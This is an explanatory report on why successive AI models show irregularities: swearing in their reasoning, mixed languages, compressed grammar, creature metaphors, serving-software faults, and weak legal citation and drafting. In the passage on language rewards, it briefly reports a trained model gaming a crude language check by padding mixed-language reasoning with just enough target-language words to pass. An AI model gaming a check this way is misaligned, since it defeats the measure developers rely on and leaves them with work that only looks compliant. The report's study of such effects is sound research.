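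Of the 102 models, 88 never swore. Хартия'97's *ИИ начал ругаться матом при решении сложных задач* (2026), an article on a Belarusian news site, reports swearing in 635 runs, 0.3 percent of the total. Two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi produced 403 of these. MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 8.2 percent of its runs and MiMo V2.6 Flash in 4.5 percent, nearly always with "wtf". Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, swore in 4.8 percent. Some of the other 11 models swore very rarely. GLM 5.3's rate was 0.05 percent, or about one run, given an average of about 2,000 runs per model.

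All 14 models that swore came out on or after July 16, 2026. The 44 older models never swore in 60,949 runs, although 23 of them returned too little reasoning for this to mean much. But 44 of the 58 newer models did not swear either, so the change after that date was limited to a few model families. Older models could also swear occasionally. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) mentions a December 2025 bug report in which Claude swore at a broken programming exercise.

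Most of these comparisons are between unlike models, but the report also contains some closely related pairs:

| Earlier model → later model | Tasks | Runs with swearing, earlier | Runs with swearing, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.5 Pro → V2.6 Pro | Terminal-Bench 4 | 0 of 198 | 19 of 198 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro → V2.6 Pro | Code Migration | 0 of 140 | 42 of 260 |
| Kimi K3 → Ember-1 | All benchmarks | 19 of 3,771 | 31 of 1,676 |

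The MiMo rows are the best evidence in this section that an update introduced an irregularity. They compare successive versions on the same benchmarks, and the differences are far too large to be chance. Inkling 2 Small also swears, which the earlier Inkling and Inkling Small never did. Ember-1 is a different case because another company, Fireworks, made it by training Kimi K3 further.

Users would rarely see this swearing, because it stays almost entirely in the chain of thought. This differs from ChatGPT's recipes, where the expletives were in the answers. The swearing also varied by task. Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" in 20 of 200 runs on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its code, but in none of 208 runs on a test of legal research.

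### Why failure and swearing go together

TechSpot reports that runs with swearing succeeded 12 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for all runs. The 12 percent figure appears to come from a small sample. Vals AI found 33 graded runs in which a model other than Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck", and 29 of them failed, a success rate of 12 percent. If the figure comes from these runs, its 95 percent confidence interval is about 5 to 27 percent. The whole interval is below 39 percent, but the figure would not cover the hundreds of runs in which a model wrote only "wtf".

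The difference may also come from the tasks. Suppose models attempt 1,000 easy tasks and succeed at 66 percent of them without ever swearing. They also attempt 1,000 hard tasks, succeed at 12 percent, and swear in 50 of these runs at random. The overall success rate is then 39 percent and the rate for runs with swearing is 12 percent, as reported. Yet on the hard tasks, a run with swearing is just as likely to succeed as one without. Difficulty lowers the success rate and produces the long, frustrating runs in which models swear, so swearing and failure go together even if neither affects the other.

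The figures for Inkling 2 Small fit this explanation. Of its 48 graded runs containing the word "fuck", 46 failed, but so did about 75 percent of all its graded runs. The model never used the word in a run of fewer than 100 steps, and used it in 29 of the 370 runs with 500 steps or more. The five benchmarks with the longest runs were also the five on which it swore most. Vals AI notes that run length varies with the benchmark, so the data can't show that length alone is responsible. A better test would compare a model's runs with swearing to its runs without swearing on the same task.

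Swearing would be a poor warning of failure for customers who can read the chain of thought, because 96 percent of Inkling 2 Small's failed runs contained none. The timing also differed between models. Swearing usually appeared in the second half of Inkling 2 Small's runs, while "fuck" mostly appeared in the first half of MiMo V2.6 Pro's, often within a few dozen steps.

MiMo V2.6 Pro swore and V2.5 Pro did not, although both worked on the same benchmarks, so the difficulty of the test tasks can't explain the difference. It might come from harder training tasks. Connor Frank, who wrote both Vals AI reports, told The Economist that he does not fully understand the cause but suspects that developers now train models on harder problems. A model then reaches more dead ends, where it may repeat the language of frustrated people from its pretraining data. Swearing also seems able to increase without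 a gain in capability. Fireworks trained Ember-1 to match Kimi K3 with about 40 percent fewer reasoning tokens, and the share of runs in which Ember-1 swore was nearly four times Kimi K3's.

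## Causes found in training experiments and developers' investigations

Frank's suspicion that harder training tasks make models swear is still a guess, because Xiaomi has not explained the change in MiMo V2.6 Pro. The causes of some other irregularities are better known. DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic have each described how an irregularity got into their products, and academic researchers have trained small models to find out which rewards produce irregularities.

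### How a reward for correct answers led to mixed languages

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the company DeepSeek, describes two reasoning models. The company trained the earlier one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for correctly answering a problem in mathematics, programming or logic and one for putting the reasoning between two markers. There was no additional reward for readable reasoning in a single language.

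For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training software compared them with each other:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

Training then made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Such a comparison can favor mixing even though the reward doesn't depend on language. Suppose eight of the 16 answers to a Chinese problem contain some English, and six of those eight are correct, compared with four of the eight written only in Chinese. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mixed answers average 0.75 and the Chinese ones 0.5. Training makes mixed answers more likely because their average is above the overall average of 0.625.

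R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, and its answers grew much longer. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. R1-Zero also followed all the instructions in only 46.6 percent of IFEval's prompts. DeepSeek suspects that the languages mixed because the pretraining text was mostly Chinese and English. Training did nothing to discourage the mixing because the reward did not penalize it.

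Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for the training stage at which mixing appears. They gave models from two families 500 mathematics problems in Chinese and in English. These are the results for the Chinese versions:

| Model | Last kind of training | Problems with mixing | Tokens in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.42% |
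| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human preferences | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B (later release) | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human preferences | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The same, with a reward for one language | 27.1% | 0.38% |

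In the Qwen family, language mixing fell when the developer trained on example answers and human preferences, and rose steeply with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. It then became much rarer in the next version of QwQ. Li, Xin and colleagues suspect that the developer had added a constraint on language.

The DeepSeek rows seem to contradict the company's account, since R1-Zero mixed languages on fewer problems than R1, the model that was supposed to fix the fault. Li, Xin and colleagues suggest that running the models at a temperature of zero may be responsible. The comparison also depends on the measure, because R1 wrote less than half as much of its text in the wrong language as R1-Zero did, and DeepSeek's language reward was based on the amount of such text.

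These seven models each mixed languages on at most 0.6 percent of the English problems. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026), which collected reasoning from 15 models in 18 languages, also notes that English prompts rarely cause mixing. Someone who works only in English therefore has little risk of seeing mixed languages, even in the chain of thought.

To see how mixing develops, Li, Xin and colleagues examined a model with 1.5 billion parameters at several points during reinforcement learning. Unlike the larger models, it mixed languages on English problems from the start. The share of its answers that mixed languages rose from 25 percent to 100 percent by step 1,800. At the start, mixed answers scored 0.44 on average and single-language ones 0.28, so training would favor mixing in the way described above. Li, Xin and colleagues write that mixed answers scored consistently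 higher, but at step 1,200 they scored lower, 0.56 against 0.61. Only 14 percent of answers were in one language by then. The percentages suggest a sample of 64 answers per step, so the 0.61 is probably an average of only nine answers.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the larger models also differ in other training stages. Li, Xin and colleagues therefore call their conclusion about it preliminary.

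### The language reward and what it cost

For R1, DeepSeek started again from the same pretrained model. It first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. During the reinforcement learning that followed, it added a third reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

If a chain of thought in English has 200 words and ten of them are Chinese, this reward is 0.95.

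Such a reward discourages mixing only where mixing improves accuracy little. In the earlier example, suppose a tenth of the words in each mixed answer are in the wrong language. The mixed answers average 0.75 + 0.9 = 1.65 and the Chinese ones 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so training still favors mixing. If both kinds of answer were correct half the time, the averages would be 1.4 and 1.5, and training would favor Chinese. With a tenth of the words in the wrong language, training favors mixing only if it raises accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

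DeepSeek measured how the language reward affected performance by training with and without it. With the reward, mathematics scores stayed about the same and programming scores fell slightly. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the overall effect as a slight loss of performance, which the company accepted because people prefer readable reasoning.

Scores from the intermediate stages show a larger drop, but it came before the language reward:

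| Score | R1-Zero | R1 after fine-tuning on examples | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | After a second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
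| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

After fine-tuning on readable examples, the model scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Later training more than closed that gap, but the final R1 still scored 4 points below R1-Zero on science and 9 points below it on the Chinese olympiad. It scored far higher than R1-Zero on programming and following instructions. These differences reflect all the training stages together, so only the experiment with and without the language reward shows how much that reward lowered performance.

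A language reward can fail if it checks only whether a response as a whole is in the right language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined models trained with a reward that depended on a program making this check, and a second reward from a stronger model that compared the reasoning with reasoning in another language. One of the trained models often wrote poor reasoning full of Chinese and English words, with just enough words in the target language to pass the program's check. DeepSeek's reward is harder to satisfy this way because every foreign word lowers it a little.

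### Whether mixing helps a model reason

If mixing languages helps a model find the right answer, preventing it should lower accuracy. Li, Xin and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B-Preview, using constrained decoding to block every token from the other language. When the model had to answer the 500 mathematics problems in Chinese without switching languages, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, from about 91 percent.

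Some of that loss may come from the blocking itself, as the paper acknowledges. The model often switches languages for a single technical term. "Undefined", for example, is one token in English, whereas the Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. Blocking the English word forces the model to use wording it would not otherwise have produced, which could disturb its reasoning even if mixing languages had no general benefit.

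On 118 questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, by contrast, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. Li, Xin and colleagues think this is because its pretraining data contained many such questions in Chinese. The model still tended to switch to English, which usually helps but hurt its performance here.

For the exam questions, the researchers compared the outcome with and without a language switch at 2,670 points in the model's reasoning. The switch turned a wrong answer into a right one in 14 percent of cases, turned a right answer into a wrong one in 10 percent, and had no effect in the other 76 percent.

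They then trained a small program to predict which switches would help, and used it to block or force them. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the mathematics problems and 2.9 points on the exam questions. Both gains are uncertain. Each test on the exam questions used about 24 of them, so a gain of 2.9 points is less than one question.

In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) found that restricting a model's language can raise accuracy, which seems to conflict with the 5.6-point loss. They studied 15 languages and forced models to reason in Latin or Chinese characters, whatever the language of the prompt. The two results are compatible if models reason best in the languages that dominate their training, because a restriction would then raise accuracy when it moves a model into one of those languages and lower it when it keeps the model out of one.

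Deliberately mixing languages can help for the same reason. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trained models for Korean on reasoning that was mostly in English but kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean. These models usually outperformed those that reasoned only in English and those that reasoned only in Korean.

Lin and Jurgens also found that correct answers were more common when the words in the other language had the right meaning, and less common when the mixing merely read smoothly. In a larger set of more than 80,000 chains of thought, reasoning mainly in English was associated with correct answers, and frequent switching with wrong ones. These are correlations, although the analysis of the smaller set accounted for differences between models, languages and questions. A model might switch more often because it is already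 having difficulty. Li, Xin and colleagues saw this in QwQ, which sometimes changed language completely when it was stuck and often failed anyway.

Language mixing in the chain of thought can therefore be useful to the model, and users who see only the final answer have little reason to object unless the mixing spreads to that answer.

### Mixed languages in final answers

*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) counted stray characters in the answers of large models on a translation test in which the output should have contained no Latin letters:

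| Model | Answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters | Answers with stray Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 2.27% | 5.07% |

The commercial models had low rates of stray characters, but only Claude's rate for Chinese and Japanese characters was zero. At GPT-5-Chat's rate, about one answer in 175 would contain a stray Chinese or Japanese character. Such slips are probably more common in translation than in ordinary English work. Stray characters had no clear connection with translation quality. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on a standard measure of translation quality, and GPT-5-Chat scored lowest although it had fewer stray characters than DeepSeek or Qwen.

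All five models date from 2025, so these figures can't show whether the leading models of late 2026 still mix languages in their answers. Developers may also overlook the problem because, as *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out, multilingual reasoning tests mostly score whether the final answer is right.

*Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) tested smaller models by putting an irrelevant sentence in a foreign language before factual questions. When the sentence was in Hindi, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 58 percent of its answers in the Hindi script. The other four models did not do this, but they declined to answer more often. Llama used the wrong script on 148 questions it had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence, and 120 of those answers were still correct in meaning. Here too, a fault in form made the loss of knowledge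 look much larger than it was. An automatic check that compared the text with an expected answer put the error rate at 71 percent, but the rate fell to 47 percent after a correction for such cases.

### Training a model to be brief

A reward for short answers can also change how a model writes. In the second experiment of their study of hard-to-read wording, Clark and colleagues tested whether pressure to save tokens makes a model prefer compressed constructions. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small downloadable model, turn short structured descriptions of events into English sentences. One description lists "he" as the person acting, "mail" as the event, "a book" as the object and "the kids" as the recipients. Both "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are correct, but the first is one token shorter.

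The reward for each sentence was

reward = correct × well formed − λ × number of tokens,

where "correct" and "well formed" are each 1 or 0, and λ (lambda) is the penalty per token. With a penalty of 0.01, a correct sentence of eight tokens earns 0.92 and one of nine tokens earns 0.91. This is a tiny difference compared with the cost of a mistake. But once the model gets nearly every sentence right, length is often all that separates one answer from another, so it decides which answers training favors.

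Three constructions in the training sentences had a short and a long version: "gave his wife a gift" or "gave a gift to his wife", "the book (that) the professor wrote", and "knew (that) the answer was wrong". A fourth pair, "picked up the book" and "picked the book up", served as a control because both versions have the same length. Clark and colleagues tried four values of λ, including zero. They ran each value three times with a second penalty, β (beta), for drifting from the original model, and three times without it.

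Without β, every run with a length penalty produced a model that almost always chose the short version. In the two constructions with an optional "that", the models did so more than 98 percent of the time. People use both versions, depending on context. For example, they are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

With β, the shift was more gradual. Training of this kind has a mathematical optimum at which

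odds of the short version = original odds × e^(λ × tokens saved / β).

Clark and colleagues set β, the weight on staying close to the original model, to 0.04. If the original model used the long and short versions equally often and the short one saves one token, the optimum is to use the short one 56 percent of the time when λ, the length penalty per token, is 0.01, 68 percent when it is 0.03, and 92 percent when it is 0.1. A developer can soften the effect of a length penalty by keeping the model close to its earlier style.

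The preference also spread to constructions that were not in the training sentences. The models dropped "that" more often after "sure" and "so". The preference rarely spread to less similar constructions. The researchers tested four, and only the possessive shifted, from "the roof of the old house" toward "the old house's roof", and only without β.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without any instruction to write compactly. It is much weaker evidence about the commercial models whose prose people find hard to read. Their developers may not use such a penalty, or may balance it with rewards for clarity. The experiment also did not cover most of the difficult features that Clark and colleagues had counted in those models, such as noun strings and verbs made from nouns. The omission it did cover is ordinary English in a phrase like "the book the professor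 wrote", although leaving out "that" every time is not.

In the runs without a length penalty, the model was rewarded only for correct, well-formed sentences, which is close to the training that Friedman blames for robotic prose. Rewarding correctness alone did not push the model toward short constructions. The share of short versions ended anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the random seed. When two wordings earn the same reward, training can apparently still settle on one of them by chance, and this may be all that explains some habits of a new version.

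R1-Zero's answers became longer during training, which is also evidence that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make text shorter. Compression would have to come from something else, such as a length penalty or a limit on how much text a model can handle.

Brevity can also reduce capability. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 was much wordier than its predecessor, which "makes it smarter on hard problems" but uses more tokens. To reduce this wordiness, Anthropic took several measures, including telling the model in Claude Code's standing instructions to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless a task required more, 100 words in a final response.

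Anthropic tested the limit internally for several weeks, found no harm, and released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16. After users complained about quality, the company removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20. Of these cases, this is the best example of capability falling because of a fix to the form of answers. But the drop appeared in one test, and training the model to be concise might have lowered capability less than a blunt instruction did.

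### OpenAI's creature words

OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors with GPT-5.1. After its launch, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

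A relative increase doesn't show how often users saw the word, since an increase from 4 to 11 answers in 100,000 would also be 175 percent. OpenAI did not find the numbers alarming at the time.

After GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in mentions of goblins, a second investigation found that they were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Under this option, "Nerdy", the model was instructed to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

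The instruction to be playful could explain some of this, but not why the habit grew from version to version. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

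During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy personality's instructions as in answers written with them, although the reward applied only to the latter. OpenAI concludes that the style had transferred. It also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, where answers reused from reinforcement learning could strengthen the habit. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had spread as well, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

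OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored mentioning them and filtered creature words out of its training data. These two changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4.

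OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex that bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and "other animals or creatures" unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI reports no loss of capability from any of these measures, but gives no before-and-after test scores.

GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. A reward for personality caused the habit, which reached GPT-5.5 through reused training data. Someone who compared only the two models might have blamed the newer model's greater capability.

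### Faults in the serving software

Stray foreign characters can also appear without any change to the model. In August and early September 2025, a fault in the servers running Claude caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in some of its English answers, which looked similar to R1-Zero's language mixing.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces out-of-place characters, such as Thai in an English sentence, to a wrong setting on some of the company's servers. The faulty servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have had almost no chance of coming next. The same fault caused syntax errors in code. It began on August 25 and affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

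Two other faults overlapped with it. One sent requests to the wrong servers, including 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A user's later requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. The other fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. An error in a compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for the chips, disrupted the step that picks out the most likely tokens.

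Each fault caused different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that by September 9 the company had fixed two faults but was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later, the company reported that it had found the causes.

On February 20, 2024, a similar fault caused ChatGPT to produce nonsensical strings of words. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes this to a change meant to improve the service, which made some graphics chips compute wrong results when the model chose its next token.

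The software around a model can also cause irregularities. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 then seemed forgetful, repeated themselves and made odd tool choices until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

That bug, the word limit and a lower default level of reasoning affected different users at different times. Together they looked like a general decline, and the company's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. None of the three changes affected API users. Anyone who switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 in Claude Code on April 16 would have got the new model and the word limit on the same day, and could easily have blamed the model for the limit's effects.

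Faults of this kind often differ from the effects of training in when and where they appear. They can begin and end on particular dates while the model's name stays the same, and they may affect only some of the ways of reaching the model. The stray Thai and Chinese characters, for example, did not appear when customers used Claude through other companies' platforms. Running the same prompts on the same dated version through a second provider is therefore a useful check.

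### What it cost to remove each irregularity

| Irregularity | Likely cause | Remedy | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed languages in R1-Zero's reasoning | Reward for correct answers, with a bilingual base model | Reward for using one language | Mathematics about the same, programming slightly worse |
| Nearly absolute preference for short constructions in a small model | Length penalty | Penalty for drifting from the original model | Not reported |
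| Wordy answers from Opus 4.7 | Not explained, but linked by Anthropic to better results on hard problems | Word limits in the instructions | 3 percent on one test, so Anthropic withdrew the limits |
| Creature words | Reward for a playful personality | Removing the reward, filtering data, adding an instruction | None reported |
| Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers | Wrong server setting | Correcting the setting | None, since the model itself did not change |

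Language mixing comes closest to being a side effect of training for capability. A reward that covers only correctness does not discourage a model from switching languages, and switching can help it find the answer. Compressed grammar results from rewarding brevity, though the evidence so far comes from one small model. The creature words and the server faults were mistakes that developers could correct without making the models less capable.

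Any trade-off that appeared was small. DeepSeek gave up a little programming performance for more readable reasoning, but the final R1 still scored well above R1-Zero there. Developers who want consistent language or natural wording may have to reward it explicitly and accept slightly lower performance. They also have to choose the measure carefully, since a model can learn to pass a crude language check while still mixing languages.

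## Tests on legal work

In most writing, irregular formatting or language doesn't change the facts, but in a legal document it can change what somebody owes or stop a court from checking an argument. Tests on legal work therefore give some idea of the harm these irregularities can do, although few compare a model with its successor.

### Why form matters in law

Suppose a shop lease defines "the Premises" as the ground floor of a five-story building and then provides:

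"The Tenant shall keep the Premises in good repair and shall insure the Premises against fire."

A model that polishes this draft might avoid the repetition by writing "shall insure the building against fire". The sentence reads more smoothly, but the tenant now has to insure four floors that other people occupy. A vaguer substitute such as "the property" would also give the parties grounds for dispute. Lawyers therefore repeat a defined term exactly, although writing guides often recommend variety.

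Clauses refer to each other by number, so if a new version merges clauses 6 and 7, a later reference to "clause 9" points to the wrong obligation. Courts normally work in an official language, so a foreign word in a formal notice could give the recipient a reason to dispute it.

Citations let a judge find the authority for an argument and see how much weight it carries. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl and Martínez, 2026) describes a case where an American court could not find a decision in a legal database because the defendants had left out its full date. The court admonished their lawyers and warned that it would disregard future case citations without an exact page.

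Formatting can also introduce substantive errors. In April 2025, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins gave a chatbot the correct title, year and link for a source and asked it only to format the citation. The chatbot returned the wrong title and authors, and the lawyer filed the citation with the court.

### Whether models can format a citation

The *Bluebook*, a manual of more than 500 pages, sets the standard rules for citing sources in American legal writing. Dahl and Martínez gave six models 914 tasks in which all the information about a source was correct and the model only had to arrange it. For example, a model had to produce "Kelo v. City of New London, 545 U.S. 469 (2005)" from the full names of the parties, the court, the year, the volume and the page.

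An answer counted as correct only if it matched the key, including italics and small capitals, apart from trivial differences such as a final period or the shape of quotation marks. The models could mark italics and small capitals with tags, so a plain-text chat window did not prevent a correct answer.

On average, the models got 42.6 percent of citations right. Claude Opus 5 did best with 51.3 percent and DeepSeek V4 Flash worst with 22.7 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42.2 percent, but this is an average of two very different results:

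| GPT-5.6 Sol | Court documents | Law review footnotes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 66.3% | 18.1% | 42.2% |
| With reasoning | 69.7% | 25.3% | 47.5% |
| With the relevant rules in the prompt | 79.2% | 47.1% | 63.1% |

The first column is relevant to a practicing lawyer. Law reviews have more elaborate typography, which accounts for much of the gap. When Dahl and Martínez ignored typeface, GPT-5.6 Sol's score with reasoning on law review footnotes rose from 25.3 to 64.5 percent, so about half of its failures there were purely typographical.

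The other failures were more serious. One model wrote that a higher court had reversed a decision but left out the words "on other grounds". A reader would conclude that the higher court had rejected the point the lawyer was citing the case for. Errors this serious were rare, and a reader could still have identified the source from many of the incorrect citations.

Access to the rules helped more with some kinds of sources than others. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on legislative documents rose from 32.6 to 79.1 percent, but its score on statutes cited from electronic databases stayed at 10.5 percent. The format for those statutes is unusually complicated.

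Scores improved most when an ordinary program did the formatting instead of the model. Dahl and Martínez had each model sort the information into named fields, which the program then arranged according to the rules. The average score rose from 42.6 to 75.0 percent, and the best result was 85.5 percent. When given correct fields, the program made no mistakes on the original tasks and got 98.2 percent of 228 new citations right, so most of the remaining errors came from the models' reading of the information. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 77.0 percent with this method, well above Opus 5's score without the program. A law office that formats citations this way depends much less on how a new model version handles italics and abbreviations.

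The study includes only one model from each developer, so it can't show whether updates improve citation format. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

In an earlier experiment, five law reviews graded a model, OpenAI's o3 at four of them and GPT-5 at the other, on the citation test they use to select student editors. At four of the five schools, the model scored below every student who was accepted. It did better against the full pool of applicants at some schools, ranking 131st of 291 at one, but came last of 119 at another. It was particularly poor at italics and small capitals, as GPT-5.6 Sol was a year later.

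### Documents that look right

Good form can also hide legal errors. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, entered three models in the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models had to write a judgment on a set of facts, and they could search legislation, commentary and earlier rulings. Each had one attempt.

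The examination's own jury graded the results. Karp and colleagues then had GPT-4o grade the same papers using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis:

| | Jury: language (of 10) | Jury: legal provisions (of 30) | Jury: total (of 100) | GPT-4o: total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 0 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50. Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, wrote a text so terse that the jury found it hard to understand. The two larger models wrote grammatical and mostly appropriate legal Polish, but they misapplied the law or cited irrelevant or nonexistent provisions. GPT-4.1's judgment looked professional enough to mislead the jury at first.

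The judgments varied more in layout than in language. For construction, the jury gave 18 of 20 points to GPT-4.1, 10 to Claude and 1 to Bielik. Claude's judgment lacked signatures, a date and a place. The jury also criticized the composition of the panel, but the paper is contradictory about how many adjudicators the case required. Claude reportedly named one when three were required, and GPT-4.1 several when one was required.

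GPT-4o gave all three papers 28 of the 30 points for legal provisions, where the jury gave none. Its grades for language were close to the jury's for the two larger models. These results suggest that a model may be unreliable for checking whether a new version is still good at legal work. GPT-4o is old, and a newer model might grade more strictly, but an office would have to check that against its own lawyers' judgments.

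More recent models also produce documents whose format is better than their content. In *Pub-LawBench*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on legal questions and on drafting parts of Chinese court documents. They scored format separately from legal content. Most models organized standard sections such as the facts correctly, but nearly all failed to complete the reasoning and the closing section in judgments.

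The format score measures layout, but it also rewards wording similar to a reference document, so a model could lose points for correct content that is worded differently. Some errors were unrelated to layout. For instance, Gemini 3 wrote a passage of legal reasoning that relied on China's Property Law, which is no longer in force. A reader without legal training would probably not notice the error.

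### Better answers with different explanations

The studies of citations and judgments don't compare successive versions. An examination for European patent attorneys allows a limited comparison, but only of models that are now old. Khera, Alamian and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations*, used 480 statements from the legal part of the preliminary examination. Models had to judge whether each statement was true and explain why. Guessing would get about 50 percent of the true-or-false answers right.

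OpenAI's o1 answered 82 percent of the questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75 percent, GPT-4o 70 percent, Claude 3 Opus 67 percent and Llama 3.1 405B 63 percent. The smallest Llama model scored 50 to 55 percent, no better than guessing. No model reached the 90 percent that Khera and colleagues took as a professional standard.

Patent professionals also rated a selection of the explanations without knowing which model had written them. Their comments show how style changed between related models:

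| | Correct answers | Explanations by the earlier model | Explanations by the later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet → 3.5 Sonnet | 58% → 75% | Regularly cited legal rules, many of them wrongly | Very short, rarely cited rules |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 61% → 66% | Very short, almost never cited rules | Sometimes a page long and colloquial, few but mostly correct citations |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly more accurate than its predecessor, but its answers would have been harder for a lawyer to check because they seldom named a rule. It is less clear whether its explanations were worse overall, since a wrong citation can do more harm than a missing one.

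DeepSeek R1's answers contained phrases such as "Wait, no", and Khera and colleagues conclude that the evaluators had often been reading the model's raw reasoning. Showing only the final answer would have removed most of this irregularity. R1's advantage in accuracy was about 24 statements, which could be due to chance.

In a separate test, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus received whole examination papers as PDF files, including tables and drawings. Opus made formatting errors and was inconsistent in how it structured the questions, while GPT-4o organized its answers coherently. Khera and colleagues don't count these errors, so their frequency is unknown. The test compared models from two companies rather than two versions of the same model.

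The same Llama model wrote differently in two installations. On Amazon's servers it explained little and gave no references, while on a local computer it was wordy and cited many sources, most of them wrong or invented. But the Amazon version received ten questions at a time and the local version only one, so the prompts may explain the difference.

### Law firms' tests of successive generations

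The Australian law firm Allens (2025) puts the same 30 questions to leading models each year. For the 2025 edition, 23 of its senior lawyers graded three attempts at every question. Each answer could earn up to five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity.

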